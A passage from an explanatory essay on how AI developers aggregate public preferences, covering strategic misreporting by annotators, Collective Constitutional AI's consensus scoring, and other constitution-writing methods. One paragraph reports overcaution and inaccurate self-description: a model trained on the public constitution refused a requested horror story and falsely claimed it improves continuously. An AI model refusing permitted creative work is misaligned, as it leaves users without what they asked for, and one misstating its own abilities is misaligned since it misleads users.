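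- **Bounded manipulation.** By misreporting its preferences, a group can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size, and can make it certain only if the group is the whole population.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, but pairwise win rates give only an upper limit on how many voters rank each response first. Of the 23 voters in the earlier example, only 8 prefer A to C, so at most 8 can rank A first. The limits for B and C are 11 and 10. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to its limit.

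| Response | Ranked first by | Upper limit | Kim and colleagues | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| B | 39% | 48% | 38% | 64% |
| C | 26% | 43% | 34% | 9% |

A's supporters are the worst served, but they still get 79 percent of their proportional share. The guarantee can be much weaker with more responses, because no method based on pairwise win rates can ensure an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. A proportional method also cannot always choose a response that beats every other response by a majority, so this method has a setting that moves it gradually towards majority rule.

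Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group got 49 percent of its share, compared with none under RLHF or Nash learning. But the method's choice beat a random film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF and 77 percent for Nash learning. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on preferences about expertise and style simulated by GPT-4.1. Compared with direct preference optimisation, the method raised the worst-served group's share only from 13 to 14 percent for expertise, and from 38 to 50 percent for style, while win rates barely changed.

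Proportionality seems most attractive for questions of taste. If 5 percent of people most want an assistant to insult its users, a proportional rule would have it do so in roughly 5 percent of conversations, unless the developer ruled out insults beforehand. The rule also counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second would not be guaranteed any share of conversations.

### When people answer strategically

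So far, everyone has answered honestly. But annotators who know how a developer will use their answers may be able to get a better result by lying. The table shows what Ann could achieve in the earlier example if the others were honest.

| Rule | Ann's lie | Her welfare if honest | Her welfare if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Doubles both weights | −1 | 3 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | Hides her liking for brevity | 0 | 1 |
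| Maximin | Hides her liking for brevity | 1 | 1.29 |
| Random person decides each choice | None helps | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Majority vote on each choice | None helps | 3 | 3 |

Under a sum of welfare, people gain by exaggerating their preferences, because a stronger stated preference counts for more. Under maximin, Ann does better by appearing worse off than she is. If she hides how much she benefits from short answers, the model becomes more cautious to compensate her.

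Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that people can benefit from lying under MaxMin-RLHF and also under a method that maximises the sum. They don't compare how easy lying is or how much people gain from it under each method, so it remains a conjecture that non-separable rules are easier to manipulate because whoever looks worst off has so much influence.

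The example gives some reason to doubt it. Ann gains more by lying under the sum than under maximin. Multiplying all her weights by the same factor can never hurt her under the sum, so she doesn't need to know what anyone else wants. Under maximin she has to choose her lie carefully. If she claimed to dislike short answers as much as she really likes them, the model would toss a coin over length as well as caution, and her welfare would fall to 0.

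When a system is trained to maximize the sum of annotators' utilities, one annotator who lies can greatly reduce total welfare. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, one annotator values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second, so a has the higher total utility. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, b is chosen instead, and that annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, a similar lie about a feature nobody values can destroy almost all the available welfare.

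Ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration too. An annotator who honestly picks the more cautious response 70 percent of the time can gain influence by picking it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for a model that matches how often annotators pick each response as closely as its features allow. If all annotators choose with perfect consistency, they have no reason to lie to such a model.

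A developer who trains hard for the highest score doesn't get that protection, because the result then follows the Borda count. Among the 23 voters, C wins, but the four who rank the responses A, B, C prefer B to C. If they pretended to rank B first, B would win with 28 points to C's 25.

### What honesty costs

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's answers matter only when that person decides, and answering honestly then gets them what they want. Voting separately on each choice is also strategyproof in the impact model, provided an extra vote never counts against the side it supports. Each person's welfare in that model is a sum over the choices, so they do best by voting honestly on each one.

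Both rules ignore how strongly people feel, as the low totals in Ann, Ben and Cara's example show. Random dictatorship lost 16 to 42 percent of total welfare in the four datasets. It can lose almost all of it in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in their more general setting. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the highest possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

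They therefore propose a method that removes most of the incentive to lie. The developer estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight on each feature. The developer then picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. In the example, the weights on caution are 2, 2 and −5, so the median is 2. The median stays at 2 even if Ann reports 4 or Cara reports −50.

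The method requires that the developer can change the average amount of each feature without affecting the others, as with the square of possible impacts. Otherwise, lying about one feature could affect another. If the developer can change features independently, and the annotators' answers cover the model's possible behaviours well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per annotator.

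Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that total welfare approaches its maximum as the numbers of annotators and answers grow. Their bound on the loss includes a term that grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, n is the number of answers each gives, and d is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 annotators and 10 features, this term falls to 1 only when each annotator gives 100,000 answers. The bound may be pessimistic, but few annotators could answer even 10,000 questions.

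The proof also assumes that the median is close to the mean when there are many annotators. That assumption is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the middle, but it fails if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. In a large population with equal numbers of people like Ann, Ben and Cara, the median weight on caution would still be 2, while the mean would be −1/3. The method would always pick the cautious response, which gives people like Cara a welfare of −4 and produces half the highest possible total.

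## How constitution-writing processes combine public input

Developers can also use public input earlier, when writing the text of an AI constitution. A developer asks people for principles, selects some of them and trains a model on those, instead of fitting weights to annotators' choices. The developer still needs a rule for selecting principles, and researchers and companies have tried very different rules.

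### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran the best-documented process. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two organizations recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't let them match by race.

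They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter may have excluded two in five adults or more.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. For each statement they could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, although its totals imply 38.)

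The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't report anything. They ranked the remaining statements by a consensus score and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in the constitution Anthropic was then using for its Claude models, because a text of similar length seemed less likely to cause problems in training.

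Finally, three researchers merged statements that made the same point, and the team reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution has 75 principles.

The researchers had also written 21 seed statements to show participants what a good statement looked like. They doubt that these affected the result, since mainly the first voters would have seen them. But participants also voted on the seeds, and at least eight of the 75 principles reuse a seed's wording, including those on torture and threatening language. These principles aren't illegitimate, since participants voted for them, but the public was partly approving ideas the researchers had supplied.

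### Group-aware consensus

The consensus score, which comes from Polis, is called group-aware consensus. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case there were two. A statement's score is the product of the agreement rates:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

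With more groups, the product has one factor for each. Multiplying is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. The lowest score in the constitution was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 percent agreement in both groups.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In the first group, 90 percent agree with statement S and 65 percent agree with statement T. In the second, 40 percent agree with S and 60 percent agree with T. The table shows how the result depends on the groups.

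| How people are grouped | S | T | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 65% | 62.5% | S |
| The two groups above | 0.360 | 0.390 | T |
| Same 200 people, but supporters of S and T spread evenly over both groups | 0.423 | 0.391 | S |
| The two groups above, plus 13 people in the second who agree with both | 0.422 | 0.420 | S |

In the third row, nobody has changed their vote on S or T, but the software has drawn the groups differently because people voted differently on other statements. A disagreement about privacy, for example, could therefore decide whether S or T ranks higher, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

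The fourth row violates separability of individuals because S overtakes T when thirteen newcomers join, even though they vote the same way on both statements. They raise the second group's agreement from 40 to 47 percent for S and from 60 to 65 percent for T. The proportional rise is larger for S, which started lower, so S takes the lead. If the same thirteen people belonged to the first group, T would stay ahead. Their votes on other statements determine which group they belong to.

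The score is a Nash product with groups in place of people. A group that agreed with S and T at the same rate would therefore not affect the comparison between them, but an individual within a group who voted the same way on both can still affect it. The rule is therefore non-separable. Researchers have already used it to train a language model, although Anthropic did not release that model as a product. Unlike a rank-weighted sum, the rule needs no extra data about bystanders, because it uses the votes that already define the groups.

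Egalitarians can defend some non-separable rules by saying that Person 1's complaint depends on how well off others are. That defence doesn't apply to the thirteen newcomers, whose influence has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. A better defence is that opinion groups reflect lasting divisions in society, and that a shared rule shouldn't rest on statements that one side rejects. That seems reasonable if the groups are real and stable, but it is weaker if adding a few statements on another topic would have produced different groups.

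A group's size doesn't affect its influence, which protects minorities but can also let an option win with much less overall support. If the second group had only 20 members and the agreement rates stayed the same, 82 percent of all participants would agree with S and 64 percent with T, but T would still win. The method also protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. If there are just two groups, people with an unusual disability or a small religion will be spread across both.

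The score mostly respects unanimous preferences. If everyone votes on statements S and T, and S has all of T's supporters and some others, S can't score lower than T. But a vote to agree doesn't show how much someone cares, so S and T tie if everyone agrees with both, even if everyone considers S far more important. Participants also voted on only a fraction of the statements. The totals imply an average of at most about 139 votes per statement, or 70 per group if the groups are equal in size. For a statement with 85 percent agreement in each group, sampling error would then typically shift the score by about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably determined which side of the cut-off many nearby statements fell on.

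A rule that rewards agreement in every group also leaves out the questions that divide people most. The constitution omitted a statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups didn't agree on them. Gabriel described a similar trade-off for an overlapping consensus, where principles with wide support often give little guidance.

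### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the Standard constitution, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The two texts share about half of their ideas. The public one puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

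| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by raters' choices | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, by raters' choices | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, calculated from how often raters preferred each model. A gap of 22 points means raters would pick the Standard model about 53 percent of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but in its text a higher score is better.) The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

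Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. Their sample conversations suggest that it did, sometimes too closely. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. Participants who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were probably not thinking of people who ask for horror stories. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and the public model wrongly claimed that it improves continuously.

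Training also gave every principle equal weight. Constitutional AI draws principles at random as it compares responses, so the one about scariness had as much influence as the one about self-harm. Merging duplicates therefore mattered, because if the researchers had kept ten people's versions of the same idea, that idea would have had ten times the weight. The Standard constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues considered weighting principles by their consensus scores but didn't, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

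### Other ways to turn opinions into text

Three other methods use rules with better-understood properties. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement that a small group can endorse. Generative social choice is a framework for writing a set of statements that represents a larger population. Grounded Constitutional AI draws principles from what people have already written about AI.

| Method | How it selects text | Property it aims for | What it gives up |
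|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Highest product of groups' agreement rates | Support in every group | Separability and independence |
| Habermas Machine | Schulze method on predicted rankings | Unanimity, with no advantage from paraphrases | Independence and consistency |
| Generative social choice | One statement for each equal share of people | Proportional representation | A single standard |
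| Grounded Constitutional AI | Fair clusters, then the most central principles | Proportional clusters | A proportional final list |

In the Habermas Machine, people first write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings using the Schulze method. People then see the winning draft and can criticize it, and the system uses their criticism to write new drafts.

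The Schulze method compares two options by the strongest chain of majorities linking them in each direction. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the earlier example, 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The chain from B to A through C has a strength of 13, which is more than the 12 from A to B, so B ranks above A. The same method ranks B above C and C above A, so B wins.

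The method never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it. If everyone ranks two paraphrases of a draft next to each other, including both can't help or hurt any other draft, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates. As with Copeland's rule, though, if two groups voting separately reach the same result, combining their votes can reverse it. The unanimity guarantee also covers only the predicted rankings, which may be wrong.

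Generative social choice produces a set of statements instead of one. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The method uses a language model to find the statement that a group of 20 would rate most highly, as measured by the rating from the group's least enthusiastic member. It adds that statement to the set, removes those 20 people, and repeats with the rest.

The guarantee concerns groups that are large enough to deserve a statement. Once each person has been matched to one of the five statements, there is no group of 20 people who all rate their matched statements below, say, 4 but would all rate the same alternative statement 4 or higher. The proof assumes that the language model finds the best statement at each step and rates statements as people would. The guarantee also relies on comparing ratings between people, so a 4 has to mean much the same for everyone.

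This rule treats disagreement in the opposite way from group-aware consensus. If 60 people strongly favoured the common good and 40 strongly favoured individual liberty, a set of five statements could contain three for the first view and two for the second. That represents people's views fairly, but a model trained on all five would have contradictory instructions. A proportional set seems better suited to a developer who plans to offer several versions of an assistant or wants a balanced list of proposals for people to debate.

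Grounded Constitutional AI builds on *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which infers principles from people's recorded choices between responses. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices, merges similar ones, and tests which help a model reproduce the choices. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues object that choices alone don't reveal people's reasons.

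In one example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two responses ask what this means, and an annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator disliked the shorter response because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the annotator's choice might guess that the annotator likes detail.

Bell and colleagues therefore use the reasons that annotators wrote alongside their choices. They add survey answers about which principles AI should follow in general, because annotators rarely comment on safety when a model already behaves well. They group the survey answers using proportionally fair clustering. Roughly, if enough of the submitted principles are similar, some cluster has to represent them reasonably closely, even if most people wrote about something else. Each cluster should represent at least three submitted principles.

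Later steps can undo some of this fairness. A language model summarises the most central principles in each cluster, and the method then keeps the summaries that are most central overall, using centrality as a rough measure of consensus. An unusual view could therefore get its own cluster and still be dropped at the end. The method also appears to count principles rather than people, so someone who lists nine has more influence on the clusters than someone who lists one.

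People who compared the new constitution with one from the older method preferred the new one, both for themselves and for general use. They also found it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded morally. This shows that reasons and survey answers are useful, but it doesn't test proportional clustering on its own, because the two constitutions also drew on different material. Models trained on the two texts scored about the same on standard tests.

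### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge responses instead of voting on principles. Pilot studies accompanied its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) early in the year, and the company published a further round that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). In that round, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

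The company then had a reasoning model rank the same responses using the text of the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80 percent could mean that everyone agrees with most of the Model Spec, or that four fifths of people agree with all of it and the rest with none. These two cases call for different responses, as do the divided and indifferent populations in the section on data. The figure also depends on the model that interprets the text, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

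OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted new wording, and the system kept the drafts that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. If closeness means agreeing on as many pairs as possible, this method resembles the linear version of the Kemeny rule and could overrule unanimous preferences for the same reason.

In the other method, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the explanations supported the proposals. The researcher noticed things that the automatic method missed, for example that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but one person can't read the explanations of a million people.

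Neither method determined the final text. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Participants never voted on the proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final versions with them. Since no fixed rule turns the rankings into text, we can't say which axioms the process satisfies. We could only check whether particular changes went against participants' unanimous preferences.

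OpenAI justifies keeping this discretion by pointing out that participants judged one prompt at a time, so they couldn't consider effects that appear only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. This is the problem of separability across cases that Flanigan and Si describe, and it is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff should make the decision, because the company could also have explained those effects to participants and asked them again.

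A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at people's reasons. It paired contested prompts with explicit criteria from the public, so that others can see why people preferred a response as well as which one they chose. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers hadn't used to build the scores. The project is a prototype with a public dataset, meant for measuring how well models meet people's criteria rather than for deciding what the Model Spec should contain.

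### The constitutions in force in 2026

The published accounts of the two best-known constitutions describe no formula for combining public input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of the spec. Public feedback is one input, along with problems found in testing, changes in safety policy and new products.

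Anthropic's account of Claude's 2026 constitution likewise describes expert feedback, not a vote. The company has always presented its public-input project as research, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) calls it an experiment in developing a more democratic process. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public supplied that principle, but Anthropic selected it from the 75.

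Writing without a formula has some advantages. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they state a trade-off precisely enough, and drafters who discuss a text can notice contradictions that would remain in a list of popular statements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to aggregation also apply less to a negotiated text than to a score. However, the people who negotiate these texts mostly work for the company, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted everyone with a stake to take part.

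The Model Spec also reduces how much people have to agree on. Many of its rules, such as those on tone and format, are defaults that users or developers can change. Its hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegal acts, apply to everyone. So public input has the least effect on the rules that users and developers can't change. How much freedom to give up for safety isn't only a technical question, though some of these rules do require expertise about risk, as OpenAI might reply.

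### Aggregation after the text is written

Developers still have to apply a finished constitution, and its principles can conflict. Suppose a developer compares two responses using three principles. "Be accurate" favours response A, while "be brief" and "be friendly" favour response B. If each principle gets one vote, B wins. If accuracy takes priority, A wins. If the developer draws one principle at random, A wins a third of the time. A language model given all three might choose either, depending on how much weight it gives to B's inaccuracy.

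In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how often such methods disagree. They used six language models and three datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of responses. For each combination of model and dataset, the model inferred principles from some of the choices, and the researchers selected up to 30 of these principles as a constitution. They then applied the same constitution to new pairs in several ways.

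| Principles | Language-model judge and majority vote agree | Judge matches people's choices | Majority vote matches people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred by the original method | 73.4% | 64.5% | 60.7% |
| After filtering and rewriting | 78.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |

Agreement of 73 percent is modest, since two methods that chose at random would agree half the time. In the first row, the judge also matched people's choices somewhat better than the principles' majority vote did. Clifford and colleagues suggest that some of the judge's success came from using its own background preferences to fill gaps in the constitution. After they removed weak principles and rewrote vague ones, the majority vote did almost as well as the judge, although the two methods still disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs.

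Even for a single principle, judgments of which response it favours vary. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on the favoured response about 73 percent of the time. The same model, asked twice, agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time. So some of the disagreement is noise, but some arises because models interpret the same words differently. Replacing the judge with a newer model could therefore change what a constitution requires, even if its text stays the same.

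These principles came from recorded choices, so the figures might differ for a constitution written by the public. But there is reason to doubt they would be much better, because the public constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", and two judges could easily apply these instructions differently.

In the earlier example, T beat S by 0.39 to 0.36. A developer could choose the selection formula carefully, include T and leave out S, then apply the constitution with a judge that disagrees with a simple vote on a quarter of comparisons. The method of applying the constitution may well affect the model's behaviour more than the difference between S and T does.

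A developer can settle some of this in the text. The Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority and requires the model to follow the higher-level rule when two conflict. OpenAI therefore has an explicit rule for resolving conflicts between principles, but none for combining people's preferences. Within a level, the document relies on examples and lists of considerations. The public could also help clarify principles. For example, participants who had agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary could have looked at the refused horror story and said whether they had meant the AI to refuse it.

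### The decisions that remain with developers

Choosing and applying principles is only part of building a system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, divide the process into stages where the people affected could have a say:

- whether to use AI for a purpose at all
- which data to collect
- who labels the data, and how to resolve their disagreements
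- which type of model to build
- what the training should optimise
- which values to teach the model
- whether the finished system is good enough to release
- which sources and rules it uses once it is running

Collective Constitutional AI opened only part of one of these stages to the public. Participants supplied principles, but the researchers used the same prompts and human feedback on helpfulness for both models. OpenAI's round concerned the same stage. In both cases, the company had already decided to build a general-purpose assistant and would decide when to release it.

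Bachmann and colleagues match each stage to a type of voting problem. To set a release standard for a system that screens job applications, for example, each group could state the largest gap in error rates between men and women that it would accept. The median answer could then be the standard, because one extreme answer can't move the median far, as with the weights Ann, Ben and Cara reported.

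One critique of Collective Constitutional AI treats the choice of a constitution as an election with many winners, where the candidates are principles. It faults the method for offering no formal guarantees and for not drawing on existing results about such elections. Under a proportional rule, a third of the participants could claim about 32 of the 95 places if they consistently backed the same distinctive ideas, whereas under group-aware consensus they might get none. The criticism is fair, but a formal guarantee isn't necessarily valuable. Proportionality would bring back the conflicting principles that the consensus score kept out, and someone would then have to decide which take priority.

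One of their axioms, *participation*, is more clearly desirable. It requires that nobody get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. Group-aware consensus can violate it. Suppose the thirteen newcomers in the earlier example agree with both statements but prefer T. T wins if they stay away, but S wins if they vote honestly.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing finished systems for such failures. A developer could compare a system's behavior with and without public input, and check whether people prefer the version without it. The comparison of Anthropic's two models came close to this test. Raters found the models about equally helpful and the Standard model slightly more harmless, so by their ratings the public's principles didn't clearly improve the model. But the raters weren't the people who had written the principles, and nobody asked them which model better reflected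 their values.

The framework doesn't specify who the affected people are or how much each group should count. Bachmann and colleagues think people should also settle these questions democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advice. Somebody would still have to decide who sits on the first council, the problem Baum illustrated with the men who voted on women's suffrage.
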